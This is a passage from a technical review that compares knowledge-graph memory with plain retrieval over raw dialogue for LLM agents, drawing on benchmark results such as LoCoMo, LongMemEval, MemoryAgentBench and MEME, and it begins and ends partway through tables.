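| Hu and colleagues, sessions | 5 sessions, about 11,000 tokens | 5 sessions, about 11,000 tokens | accuracy +13.2 |
| Hu and colleagues, entries | 20 session notes, about 5,400 tokens | 20 descriptions, about 460 tokens | accuracy −6.2 |
| Sun | 25 turns | 25 turns | recall +4.7, F1 +0.5 (uncertain) |
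| Rusu and colleagues | 5 turns | up to 15 nodes and their edges | accuracy −8.2 |

These results suggest using a graph to find passages and then giving the reader the passages themselves. This improved the search in both experiments that tried it and did no clear harm to the answers. Giving the reader the graph's entries in place of the dialogue usually made the answers worse. *Memory in the LLM Era* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 memory systems under the same conditions, similarly recommends keeping the raw dialogue even when triples organise it.

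### Do graphs help when a question needs several facts?

A graph should help most with multi-hop questions, but Sun gives no matched flat results for them. Across four combinations of extractor and embedding model, the graph search found 61.5% to 67.3% of the evidence for multi-hop questions and 91.1% to 92.7% for single-hop questions. The closest thing to a baseline is the flat search in the original LoCoMo paper, which used a different embedding model and found 62.5% for multi-hop questions and 87.1% for single-hop questions. These results don't suggest that the gain was concentrated in multi-hop questions, and we wouldn't expect it to be, since Sun's rule doesn't follow chains.

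Wu and colleagues provide a better test. Their memory system arranges summaries of the dialogue in a tree, with general summaries above more detailed ones. They also tested one version without the tree and another that replaced it with a knowledge graph built in the same way as Zep's. Qwen3.5-9B was the reader in every version. The table shows F1 on LoCoMo.

| Question type | No tree or graph | Graph | Tree |
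| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-hop | 45.8 | 45.5 | 49.6 |
| Multi-hop | 35.2 | 33.7 | 36.9 |
| Temporal | 31.9 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| Open-domain | 14.3 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| All | 39.0 | 40.6 | 43.4 |

The paper concludes from the last two columns that the tree gives stronger and more balanced results. In the first two columns, which are more informative for our purposes, adding the graph raised the overall score by 1.6 points. The gain came from temporal and open-domain questions, while the multi-hop score fell by 1.5 points.

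The same thing happened in a second pair, where the system processed memories one at a time instead of grouping related turns into segments. The graph raised the temporal score from 28.1 to 40.9 and lowered the multi-hop score from 35.6 to 26.8. Wu and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The smaller multi-hop loss in the first pair could be chance, but a drop of almost 9 points over 282 questions probably isn't.

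They attribute the temporal gain to the dates that this kind of graph stores with its nodes and edges. A flat list of facts could store the same dates, so the experiment shows that something in the graph produced the gain, but not that the links did.

The best evidence for graphs on questions that span sessions comes from the same paper's comparison of Mem0 with and without its graph. Both versions used the same reader and embedding model, and the table gives F1 on LongMemEval for two sizes of reader.

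| Question type | Mem0, 9B reader | With graph, 9B | Mem0, 27B reader | With graph, 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated by the user | 56.5 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Stated by the assistant | 47.8 | 22.9 | 50.1 | 41.9 |
| Several sessions | 25.5 | 30.7 | 33.0 | 38.5 |
| Timing of events | 29.7 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Changed facts | 36.7 | 40.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| All | 34.2 | 35.0 | 42.2 | 43.4 |

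With both readers, the graph version of Mem0 scored about 5 points higher than the plain version on questions about several sessions, but lower on questions about what the assistant had said. These gains and losses nearly cancel out in the overall scores. In this paper's implementation, however, plain Mem0 stores raw messages and summarised facts, while the graph version stores triples. The gain may therefore come from the links, or from triples being short enough for ten of them to cover more sessions.

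On LoCoMo, the ranking of the same pair changed with the reader model. With the 9B reader, the judge accepted 68.8% of plain Mem0's answers to multi-hop questions and 57.1% of the graph version's. With the 27B reader, the graph version was ahead, 78.4% to 74.5%. A larger model may be better at working out what a bare triple means. That would also fit Hu and colleagues' finding that, compared with flat search over sessions, the graph's entries lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy more than GPT-4o's.

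A question can also need facts from several sessions without needing a chain to link them. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a user asks which two hobbies led them to join online communities. The answer is photography and cooking, which come from separate sessions. The graph search found both sessions, while flat search found only the one about cooking, and the language model then guessed that the other hobby was reading. Hu and colleagues attribute the graph's success to topology awareness. However, this search followed no edges, and both sessions mention online communities, so a good index entry for each was enough.

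Mara's question does need a chain, as do the questions in MuSiQue. Kashyap and colleagues tested their smaller graph on 1,000 of those questions, with an improved extraction prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reader. F1 was 66.1 on two-hop questions, 62.0 on three-hop questions and 35.2 on four-hop questions. The system usually failed on the longest chains, even with a graph and a fairly strong reader. Without a flat search over the same passages, we can't tell whether flat search would have failed on shorter chains.

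## Does ordinary search over the raw dialogue do as well?

Most experiments so far compared graphs with a basic flat search, which developers can improve without a graph by adding a reranker, retrieving more text, or letting a model search several times. With these improvements, search over the raw dialogue matches or beats most memory systems on the standard benchmarks. But it still misses links in chains of facts, and few of the benchmark comparisons include a true knowledge graph.

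### How RAW-RAG works

Bao and colleagues built RAW-RAG to test how well plain search could perform. It searches the raw dialogue without extracting facts, writing summaries or storing links.

1. It cuts the dialogue, with dates and speakers' names, into windows of 256 tokens. Neighbouring windows share 32 tokens.
2. It computes an embedding for each window.
3. When a question comes in, it takes the 128 windows with the highest cosine similarity.
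4. A reranker picks the best 15 of these.
5. The reader receives those 15, usually expanded to complete turns, and answers.

On LoCoMo, the third step removes very little. A new window starts every 224 tokens, so a conversation of 16,000 tokens has about 71 windows, and all of them reach the reranker. Zhou and Han count about 24,000 tokens per conversation, which would make 107 windows. The reader gets about 4,800 tokens, between a fifth and a third of the conversation. LongMemEval is a harder test of search because its S histories have about 500 windows and the reader gets only a tenth of the text.

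| Benchmark | Reader | RAW-RAG | Best other memory system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4o-mini | 89.07% | 88.12% (MemMachine) |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 93.70% | 93.05% (EverMemOS) |
| LongMemEval-S | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.53% | 87.40% (Memora) |
| MEME | GPT-4o-mini | 39.30% | 37.06% (MemMachine) |
| MEME | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.19% | 44.71% (MemMachine) |
| MemoryAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 48.32% | 43.84% (Memora) |
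| MemoryAgentBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.41% | 47.88% (Memora) |

RAW-RAG came first in six of the seven comparisons, but several of its leads are tiny. On LongMemEval, it is ahead by less than one question out of 500. LoCoMo can hardly separate the best systems any more, because its answer key has errors and even a perfect system should score only about 93.6%. Many of the other systems' scores on these two benchmarks come from earlier papers. The larger leads on MemoryAgentBench are better evidence, because all the systems there went through the same procedure. RAW-RAG also kept its lead there when the reader model was limited to 5,000 tokens of evidence.

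RAW-RAG scored lower than other systems on some kinds of question. On LongMemEval's 121 answerable questions that each draw on several sessions, it scored 76.3%, or 78.8% with stronger search models. EMem, which stores each event as a sentence, scored 82.1%, and its graph version, EMem-G, scored 82.6%. Since EMem did almost as well without the graph, the advantage probably comes from storing events as complete statements. On PersonaMem-v2, where the task is to pick the reply that best suits a particular user, RAW-RAG scored 49.6% and came third of seven. EverMemOS, which keeps a profile of each user, scored 53.3%.

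### Why plain search used to score so badly

Plain retrieval with GPT-4o-mini scored 30.2% on LoCoMo in one earlier paper and 61.0% in the Mem0 paper, while RAW-RAG scores 89.1%. Bao and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier evaluations and found that many used very long pieces of text, retrieved only a few pieces, or had no reranker. The paper that reported 30.2% split the dialogue into pieces of 4,096 tokens.

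Their ablations on MemoryAgentBench support only part of this explanation. Removing the reranker lowered the total by 3.9 points. Giving the reader one window instead of 15 lowered it by 11.7 points, but giving it five lowered it by only 1.2. Changing the window size between 128 and 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. They didn't test pieces of 4,096 tokens.

The prompt may also have helped. On LoCoMo and LongMemEval, RAW-RAG's reader works through seven written steps. In the third, it lists the people, places and events that appear in more than one retrieved passage, then infers what follows from combining them. The reader thus makes connections after seeing the question that a graph is supposed to make in advance. None of the ablations removes this step, so we don't know how much RAW-RAG depends on it.

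### Adding a graph to RAW-RAG

Bao and colleagues added three kinds of processing to RAW-RAG and tested each on MemoryAgentBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. The total score is the average of the scores for four abilities.

| Version | Finding facts | Learning from examples | Long-range understanding | Conflicting facts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAW-RAG | 67.9 | 47.7 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 48.3 |
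| With graph expansion | 65.4 | 46.5 | 31.7 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| With summaries added to the windows | 67.5 | 45.9 | 29.6 | 27.0 | 42.5 |
| With atomic facts in place of the windows | 57.3 | 15.4 | 21.2 | 21.0 | 28.7 |

The graph lowered the total by 5.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 7.5. However, its nodes were pieces of raw text and its links had no labels, so it wasn't a knowledge graph. A language model compared each new piece with up to ten of the most similar earlier pieces and linked it to any that it judged to be related. At question time, the system started from the 32 pieces closest to the question instead of 128, added everything linked to them, and used the reranker to choose 15.

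This kind of expansion could help answer the question about Mara's summer leave, because a link from session 1 or session 20 could bring in session 9, which flat search tends to miss. But the reranker then compares session 9 with a question about time off, without using the passages it connects, and may discard it. *BridgeRAG* avoids this by including the best passage from the first search when it rates each candidate.

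Conflicting facts accounted for 4.9 of the 5.8 points lost with the graph, as the score on them fell from 46.0 to 26.5. The average over the other three abilities fell only from 49.1 to 47.9. Bao and colleagues don't explain the drop. The smaller starting set may have contributed, because a fact ranked between 33rd and 128th could now reach the reranker only through a link. The version with summaries but no graph scored almost as low on conflicting facts, so the links may not be the main cause.

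The test is therefore evidence against one way of linking similar passages, on a benchmark made up largely of documents, novels and numbered facts. Linking similar sessions also lowered retrieval scores in the LongMemEval experiment by Hu, Wei and colleagues. Neither result is much evidence for or against graphs of entities and labelled relations.

The version with atomic facts lost far more, but it also gave the reader much less text. The extractor replaced each window with at most six facts of up to 28 words each, and the reader received 15 facts instead of 15 windows. This cut the text from about 3,550 tokens to at most 420 words, plus details such as dates and short quotations. The largest loss was in learning from labelled examples, perhaps because rewriting an example can separate it from its label.

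Few of the 12 memory systems in the main comparison store a knowledge graph. The appendix adds some that do, and RAW-RAG outscores all of them overall. With GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, Zep scored 81.1% and RAW-RAG 89.1%. On the multi-hop questions, Zep scored 72.0% and RAW-RAG 86.9%. When the model had to give the shortest possible answer, Mem0-G scored 68.4% and RAW-RAG 85.8%. EMem-G came closest, scoring 84.9% on LongMemEval's answerable questions, compared with 87.8% for RAW-RAG. All the graph systems' scores come from other papers, and because the comparisons are between whole systems, they don't isolate the effect of the graph.

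### Finding the answer without the path to it

Bao and colleagues measured coverage and utilization separately to see why raw text did well. Coverage is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contains enough evidence, and utilization is the reader's accuracy on those questions. Their product is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly from enough evidence.

On MemoryAgentBench, RAW-RAG retrieved enough evidence for 45.3% of the questions, while the other six systems did so for 19.1% to 40.0%. Utilization varied much less, from 80% to 90%, so the systems differed mainly in what they retrieved.

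On MEME, RAW-RAG again had the highest coverage, 76.4%, but its utilization was only 73.8%. MemMachine, which keeps the original messages alongside extracted facts, had 70.4% coverage and 82.7% utilization. The products are 56.3% for RAW-RAG and 58.2% for MemMachine, so MemMachine answered slightly more questions correctly from sufficient evidence. (RAW-RAG's official MEME score is still higher with this reader, because the benchmark weights the questions differently.)

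A retrieved passage can contain the answer without showing why it is the answer. For Mara, a search might return 3 July without the sentences connecting that date to her. Bao and colleagues tested for this on 264 MEME questions about sequences of changes or the consequences of a change. They used a judge model to check whether the retrieved text contained the right values, and whether it also contained the order of events or the rules connecting them.

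RAW-RAG retrieved the values for 239 questions and the full path for 149 of those, or 62%. The share was 57% for MemMachine, between 48% and 50% for EverMemOS, EMem and Mem0, 24% for MemOS and 10% for MemU. MemOS found the values almost as often as RAW-RAG, so its low share comes from missing connections. But even RAW-RAG missed the full path for 90 of the questions where it had found the values, and this is the weakness graphs are meant to fix. The test didn't include Zep, Mem0-G or EMem-G, so we don't know whether a graph would have done better.

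### Is the evidence missing from the store?

A system can miss a path because its search fails to find it in the store or because the extractor never saved it. Bao and colleagues tried to separate these problems by giving the reader, GPT-4o-mini, nearly ideal access to everything each system had stored for MEME. They used the answer key to select the most relevant items, up to 5,000 tokens, and told the reader how to handle each type of question. As a control, they selected original sessions with the same information, and the reader scored 61.6%.

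| System | With its own search | With ideal access to its store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAW-RAG | 39.3% | 57.5% |
| MemMachine | 37.1% | 57.5% |
| EverMemOS | 21.6% | 51.6% |
| EMem | 33.8% | 48.4% |
| MemOS | 30.2% | 45.1% |
| Mem0 | 27.8% | 32.3% |
| MemU | 19.9% | 31.1% |

The two systems that keep the original text came closest to the control. EverMemOS gained 30 points, so its search had been missing much of the useful information in its store. Mem0 gained only 4.5 points, which suggests that much of what the reader needed was no longer in its store. Removing the token limit didn't close the gaps.

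The gaps may still exaggerate how much the extractors lost. RAW-RAG stores the whole dialogue but scored 4 points below the control, so selecting and arranging the evidence must account for some of the difference. Evidence was also selected by matching exact phrases from the answer key, which favours original wording over paraphrase. For Mem0, only the final state of the store was available, so facts it had overwritten were missing even for questions about earlier points in the dialogue.

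A simpler experiment on LoCoMo found smaller losses from extraction. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) combined three kinds of stored text with three kinds of search. The first search used BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words, and the second used embeddings. The third pooled the results of the other two and reranked them with a language model. GPT-5-mini answered the questions from the top five items.

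| What the system stores | Keyword search | Embedding search | Both, with reranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw dialogue, three turns at a time | 59.2% | 77.9% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 49.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 62.7% | 70.1% | 73.3% |

Raw dialogue beat extracted facts by 4 to 10 points with every search method. Changing the search method usually made a bigger difference, up to 28 points for the extracted facts. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the stored text changes scores by 3 to 8 points, but their results for keyword search differ by 13 points. As in several earlier experiments, the raw version probably gave the reader more text, because three turns of dialogue are usually longer than one extracted fact.

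### Letting the model search several times

RAW-RAG searches once, using the user's question as written. ReFind, a system from August 2026, lets a language model choose keywords, read the results, save useful passages and search again. Li, Zhang and colleagues modelled it on how people look for old messages (*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, 2026). Each search returns five matching turns with the two turns on either side. The model can limit a search by date, and later searches skip sessions it has already seen.

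ReFind also favours turns from sessions with several matches. If a turn ranks r₁ among all turns and its session ranks r₂ among all sessions, its score is

score = 1 / (60 + r₁) + 1 / (60 + r₂)

The third-best turn scores 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.0323 if it comes from the best session. The best turn ranks lower if it comes from the tenth-best session, because it then scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307.

Repeated searches can follow Mara's chain without any stored links. But ReFind allows only four steps before it answers, and saving a passage seems to count as a step. The average question took about 2.5 searches and five model calls, including the answer. Three searches with a passage saved after each would need six steps, so ReFind might run out of steps before it had collected the whole chain.

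Li and colleagues compared ReFind's scores on six MemoryAgentBench tasks with published scores for other systems, all using GPT-4o-mini. HippoRAG 2 scored highest among the graph systems.

| Task | One keyword search | HippoRAG 2 | ReFind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents, single-hop | 66.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 |
| Documents, multi-hop | 56.0 | 66.0 | 69.0 |
| LongMemEval | 45.3 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| Next event in a story | 74.6 | 67.6 | 74.1 |
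| Changed facts, single-hop | 48.0 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Changed facts, multi-hop | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Average | 48.8 | 53.2 | 58.2 |

ReFind has the best average, but on the two tasks closest to our question it beats the graph by only three questions out of 100 (multi-hop documents) and two out of 300 (LongMemEval). HippoRAG 2 beats a single keyword search by 10 points on the multi-hop documents. A graph therefore seems to help a system that searches once, but a system that searches repeatedly can do about as well without one.

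With GPT-5-mini, ReFind averaged 93.2% on 50 LongMemEval-S questions and 89.3% on 15 questions with longer histories. HippoRAG 2 scored 80.0% and 66.7%. The second set is too small to support a ranking, since each question is worth 6.7 points. Limiting ReFind to one search lowered its scores to 84.7% and 68.9%. Leaving out the neighbouring turns lowered its score on the 50 questions to 84.0%.

*Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds AI agents, tested an earlier and simpler version of this idea. Its agent searched the LoCoMo conversations, stored in ordinary files, by meaning or by exact text. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.5% reported for Mem0-G. Letta argues that language models have had a lot of training with file tools and can write better queries than the original question, such as "Calvin motivation setbacks" for a question about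 how Calvin stays motivated. But GPT-4o-mini scores 72% to 73% by reading the whole dialogue, so file search was only slightly better than using no memory system. Letta also took Mem0-G's score from a different test setup and gives no separate results for multi-hop questions.

The advantage of searching at question time may extend beyond conversation. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) compares eight memory systems on five families of tasks, some involving records of an agent's actions. An agent that searched only when given a question performed most consistently. Some of the other systems discarded details of individual steps when building their memories.

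### Fact slots against keyword search

*Retrieval Beats Cheap Structured Memory* (2026) tests a structured store much simpler than a graph. Each slot holds the latest value of one fact, such as Mara's workplace, and a small model with 8 billion parameters fills in the slots. On 72 LongMemEval questions about facts that changed, keyword search over the dialogue scored 73.6% and the slots scored 37.5%, even though their design should suit such questions.

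Most of that gap came from the extractor. When a 70-billion-parameter model filled the slots, the score rose 29.2 points, to about 67%. That is only five fewer correct answers than keyword search, although running the larger extractor cost more than rereading the whole history.

Keyword search found only about 13% of the annotated evidence turns for LoCoMo's multi-hop questions, which depend on facts in different places. The embedding search in the original LoCoMo paper found 62.5%, so this isn't a limit of flat search in general. On 254 LongMemEval questions about several sessions, timing or missing information, keyword search scored 10.2 points below reading the full history. Combining slots with search did not score significantly differently from reading the full history. Even a poor structured store can therefore be useful if the system also keeps the raw text.

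### The case for keeping a graph

Supporters of structured memory argue that these benchmarks mostly test retrieval. Mem0 says they don't measure whether a system replaces outdated facts and keeps one user's memories out of another user's answers. In Emergence AI's *Emergence is The *New* New State of the Art in Agent Memory*, a simple retrieval system scores 82.4% on LongMemEval, the same as GPT-4o in the "oracle" condition, but the company still expects knowledge graphs to be vital for solving the wider problem of memory.

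*Structure Beats Scale*, a developer's account of his own system, argues that some apparent reasoning errors come from how the facts are stored. For example, telling the model to use the latest value won't work if the store has no dates that a program can compare. The evidence is weak because the developer used only 120 questions and credits the gains to the graph along with other changes, such as using smaller pieces of text and splitting up the question.

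EMem is a more direct test, because its versions with and without a graph start from the same extracted events. With GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, the graph raised the multi-hop score from 70.2% to 74.7%, but small losses elsewhere left the overall score at 78.0%. With GPT-4.1-mini, the multi-hop gain was only 0.6 points. On LongMemEval, the graph raised GPT-4o-mini's score on questions about timing from 69.8% to 74.8%, but lowered its score on questions about several sessions from 78.0% to 73.6%. The LongMemEval average rose by 1.9 points with both models. Graph search can therefore help with some questions, but the gains for these models are modest and inconsistent.

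The matched experiments suggested a compromise, using the graph as an index to the original text. *Agent Memory Systems and Knowledge Graphs* describes how Graphiti, Zep's open-source graph software, stores the original input each fact came from, and argues that following the graph's edges is worthwhile for questions such as "who owns the dog that had the checkup".

The MemoryAgentBench scores that Li and colleagues collected fit this approach. HippoRAG 2, which uses its graph to rank original passages, averaged 53.2, compared with 48.8 for one keyword search and 41.8 for the best embedding search. Zep averaged 26.6, and GraphRAG, which builds a graph of entities and summarises groups of them, averaged 29.9. These scores compare whole systems, so the graphs may not explain the differences. A cleaner test would add an entity graph to RAW-RAG while keeping its 128 candidates, its reranker and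 its raw text. Bao and colleagues ran a test close to this, but their graph linked similar passages instead of entities and started from only 32 passages.

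## Does structure help when facts change or depend on one another?

After session 26, a model can no longer use the Halden clinic's closing date to answer the question about Mara's summer. Her news can require three different operations on the store.

| Operation | Question it matters for | Right answer after session 26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the old value | Where does Mara work? | Bergen General |
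| Keep the history | Where did Mara work before? | the Halden clinic |
| Withdraw what depended on the old value | From when is Mara off work? | unknown |

The difficulty of the last operation depends on what the system stored. If the graph holds only the original triples and the system joins them when the user asks a question, ending the old "works at" edge is enough. But if the assistant worked out the answer in session 20 and the extractor saved it as (Mara, off work from, 3 July), nothing the user says in session 26 contradicts that triple. To withdraw it, the system needs a record that it depended on Mara's old job.

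### Recording when a fact held

Zep's graph keeps two timelines. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) calls them valid time, when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time, when the database stored or changed it. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four timestamps on each edge, two for each timeline. Suppose the user says on 4 March that Mara started at the clinic on 2 March, and says on 10 June that she moved on 1 June. If the database stores each statement the day it is made, the valid times are 2 March and 1 June, and the transaction times are 4 March and 10 June.

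| Fact | True from | True until | Stored on | Marked as ended on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Mara, works at, Halden clinic) | 2 March | 1 June | 4 March | 10 June |
| (Mara, works at, Bergen General) | 1 June | – | 10 June | – |

When a new edge arrives, a language model checks it against related edges for contradictions. If two contradictory facts overlap in time, Zep sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. It deletes nothing, and the reader receives each fact with its dates. The second timeline explains past mistakes. If the assistant gave the wrong workplace on 5 June, the table shows that Zep hadn't yet recorded the move.

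This relies on the model recognising a contradiction. People can have two jobs, so two "works at" edges don't necessarily conflict. If the model misses a real conflict, both jobs look current. If Mara only takes a Saturday shift at Bergen General, the model might mark a job she still has as ended. Zep also favours newer information, so a careless later remark could override a correct fact. Because the model looks for contradictions, it could easily leave (Mara, off work from, 3 July) in place, since nothing directly contradicts it.

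An append-only store adds facts and never changes them, so the reader has to choose between old and new statements. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes one such system, APEX-MEM, and RAW-RAG works similarly. Nothing is lost, but the search has to return both statements. If it returns only session 9, the reader can't tell that Mara has moved. The same paper describes two systems that handle dependent facts directly. StateMem records which facts depend on others, and CUPMem searches for memories affected by each new change and revises them.

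### Turning off Mem0's updates

Mem0 originally had a language model decide whether to add each new fact, use it to update or delete an old one, or do nothing. Bao and colleagues found that updates and deletions made up 4.4% of 33,902 decisions on LoCoMo and 2.5% of 428,858 on LongMemEval. Many of the updates were duplicates or malformed, so only 1.9% of all decisions on LoCoMo and 1.3% on LongMemEval changed or removed stored text.

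They then ran Mem0 on LoCoMo with every update turned into an addition and every deletion ignored.

| LoCoMo questions | With updates and deletions | Additions only | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-hop | 77.1% | 78.3% | +1.2 |
| Multi-hop | 63.2% | 64.7% | +1.4 |
| Temporal | 49.7% | 53.1% | +3.3 |
| Open-domain | 53.5% | 60.4% | +6.9 |
| All | 67.4% | 69.4% | +2.1 |

The overall gain is about 32 questions out of 1,540. It fits Mem0's own later explanation that overwriting had sometimes destroyed useful information.

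But LoCoMo is a poor test of updating because it has no category for changed facts. A system gains little by keeping facts current and loses points whenever it overwrites something it should have kept. Mem0's updates did more harm than good on LoCoMo, but this doesn't show that updating is useless.

LongMemEval is a better test, since 78 of its 500 questions are about changed facts, but simple methods already do well on them. On the 72 that have an answer, EMem scored 95.4% with GPT-4.1-mini, while its graph version and RAW-RAG both scored 94.4%. Zep scored 74.4% on all 78 in an earlier paper, and RAW-RAG scored 92.3% under matching conditions. These questions are probably easy for a model that receives both dated statements, because it only has to choose the later one. On HaluMem, too, the best index Hu, Wei and colleagues tested was flat and never updated its entries. QGMem's records of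 how facts changed helped, but only by about two points on average.

### Chains of facts that change

FactConsolidation, the part of MemoryAgentBench about conflicting facts, has far more changed facts. *MoM* (2026) found that between 55% and 63% of its facts are overwritten at least once. In the MemoryAgentBench paper, Hu and colleagues numbered the statements, and when two conflict, the system should trust the one with the higher number. A multi-hop question might ask where a person's spouse died. The answer depends on who the spouse is and where that spouse died, and either fact may have changed.

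No retrieval or memory system in that paper scored above 7% on the multi-hop questions. Zep scored 3%, no better than keyword search. Its time model probably had little information to use, because the statements have serial numbers instead of dates.

Later systems have done better. *MindMemOS* (2026) reports that its score with GPT-5-mini rose from 19% to 25% after a step that consolidates the stored memories. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested six systems on the shorter lists and argues that most remaining errors come from reasoning over the chain, and that replacing old facts perfectly would therefore not fix them.

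The best multi-hop result comes from a program that uses no language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote 35 patterns that turn the numbered statements into triples. For each subject and relation, the program keeps only the latest object. It answers questions by following up to six edges. The program is in effect a small knowledge graph.

| Multi-hop accuracy | 6,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 262,000 tokens | Average of four lengths |
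| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best retrieval or memory system (Hu and colleagues) | – | – | 7% | – |
| GPT-5-mini, whole list | – | – | 28% | – |
| o4-mini, whole list | 80% | 14% | – | – |
| Six systems in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* | 28–37% | 17–19% | – | – |
| *MindMemOS* with GPT-5-mini | – | – | – | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole list | – | – | – | 60% |
| Program with fixed patterns | 95% | 62% | 36% | 66.5% |

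On the longest list, the program got 36 of 100 questions right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 4 of those 36. This is good evidence that a graph can handle chains of changing facts once the right triples are in it. The program also parsed 98.6% of the statements in the three lists it hadn't been developed on, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp wrote its patterns for sentences that follow fixed templates, and people don't talk that way.

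Language models extract facts much less reliably, even from these simple statements. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini found both groups of facts needed for only 34 of 100 multi-hop questions when it extracted them in one step. The structured method then did worse than the flat one. When the model extracted the facts for each hop separately, the structured method scored 14 points higher than the flat one. But on a new sample from the 32,000-token list, extraction recall for multi-hop questions was only 12%.

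The answer key also marks some correctly updated answers wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 60 of the 400 multi-hop questions have an official answer that depends on an overwritten statement. One asks for the capital of the country where the footballer Rogério Ceni's sport began. The list first gives India's capital as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, but the official answer is New Delhi. Gemini got 8% of these 60 questions right, compared with 74% of the multi-hop questions that the program solved. At 262,000 tokens, they make up a third of the multi-hop questions, so a system that follows the benchmark's rule perfectly could score only about 66%.

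### When one change should alter another fact

The list in FactConsolidation includes every new value, whereas *MEME* tests whether a system can work out a change that nobody states. *MEME* uses two hand-drawn graphs, one about a person's life and one about a software project, with arrows from each fact to the facts that depend on it, such as from a health condition to the medication it determines. A language model turned parts of these graphs into dialogues, using invented names so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew. There is a rule for the change in Cascade questions but not in Absence questions.

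In the main test, GPT-4.1-mini both maintained the memories and answered the questions.

| System | Exact recall | Aggregation | Tracking | Deletion | Cascade | Absence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole dialogue | 100% | 27% | 69% | 45% | 3% | 3% |
| Keyword search | 100% | 5% | 16% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| Embedding search | 96% | 33% | 46% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 67% | 35% | 43% | 21% | 3% | 0% |
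| Graphiti (knowledge graph) | 3% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| One text file edited by a model | 94% | 45% | 77% | 25% | 5% | 6% |
| Wiki compiled by a model | 11% | 18% | 27% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

Zep's Graphiti is the only knowledge graph here, but we can learn little from its results about whether links help with dependent facts. It scored 3% on exact recall, and a Cascade answer counts only if the system could also recall the value before the change. A system that can hardly recall single facts will therefore fail Cascade questions however well its links work.

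Bao and colleagues tested eight other configurations, none with a knowledge graph, and all of them scored below 10% on Cascade questions with both readers. The best was Memora, with 9.1% using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RAW-RAG scored 4.3% with GPT-4o-mini and 3.7% with DeepSeek, so keeping the original wording wasn't enough either. DeepSeek did far better with the whole dialogue or hand-picked sessions, so with this reader the memory systems were the main obstacle. (Their Absence scores seem to include ten questions that *MEME* later removed because the dialogue stated the new value after all.)

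*MEME* traces one Cascade failure through each system. Graphiti had stored the rule, the old value and the change, but its search returned only the rule and the old value. Embedding search and Mem0 also returned the change, but the reader still gave the old value. Retrieving more text didn't raise Cascade scores. With 20 or 40 items, the retrieved text contained both the rule and the change for 45% of the remaining Cascade failures and 84% of the Absence failures. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the reader didn't help with Cascade questions either.

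The biggest improvement came from working out the consequences of a change when it arrived. On 20 episodes, the researchers had Opus 4.7 maintain the text file and Sonnet 4 answer the questions. Opus wrote down what each value depended on, and when something changed, it looked for dependent entries and rewrote them. In our example, the file might contain "Mara is off from 3 July, as long as she works at the Halden clinic". After session 26, Opus could change this to "unknown", and a later search would find the updated line directly.

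Cascade accuracy rose from 0% to 32% and Absence accuracy from 8% to 60%, compared with the same file maintained by GPT-4.1-mini. But Tracking accuracy fell from 70% to 20% and exact recall from 95% to 60%. Rewriting entries in place may have removed the old values that Tracking questions ask for. Zep's timestamps are meant to prevent this loss. Processing also cost about 23 times as much.

Opus didn't help Graphiti, which scored 0% on Cascade and 4% on Absence. *MEME* attributes this to triple extraction, which removes wording such as "as long as she works at the Halden clinic". So recording dependencies seems to help, but an ordinary knowledge graph doesn't record them. It has an edge from Mara to the clinic and another from the clinic to the date, but no edge showing that her leave depends on her job. StateMem and CUPMem try to track these dependencies, but *MEME* didn't test them.

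### Questions about how a project changed course

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Twists and Turns*, study another kind of dependency, between the steps of a research or software project. People test an idea, drop it after a bad result and sometimes return to it. The paper's benchmark, LExMem, has 2,018 questions about 224 dialogues on such projects, which average 88,000 tokens. To build the dialogues, Dai and colleagues first had a language model generate a graph of steps, with relations such as "supports", "refutes" and "revives". They then added more reversals, filled in project details and turned each step into several turns of dialogue.

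They also built a memory system, LExGraph, which has to construct its own graph from the dialogue. It divides the dialogue into segments and stores each segment's original turns with a summary and a list of facts. It links each new segment to an earlier one that it continues, and a language model can add links to related segments elsewhere. The search combines keywords and embeddings, then adds the neighbours of the best matches. The reader receives the original turns for the matches, but only the summaries and facts for their neighbours. It also receives descriptions of the links.

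The table shows accuracy with Qwen-3.8 27B as the reader.

| What the reader received | Closely linked steps | Distant steps | Steps of one kind | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole dialogue | 65.7% | 61.6% | 48.9% | 58.4% |
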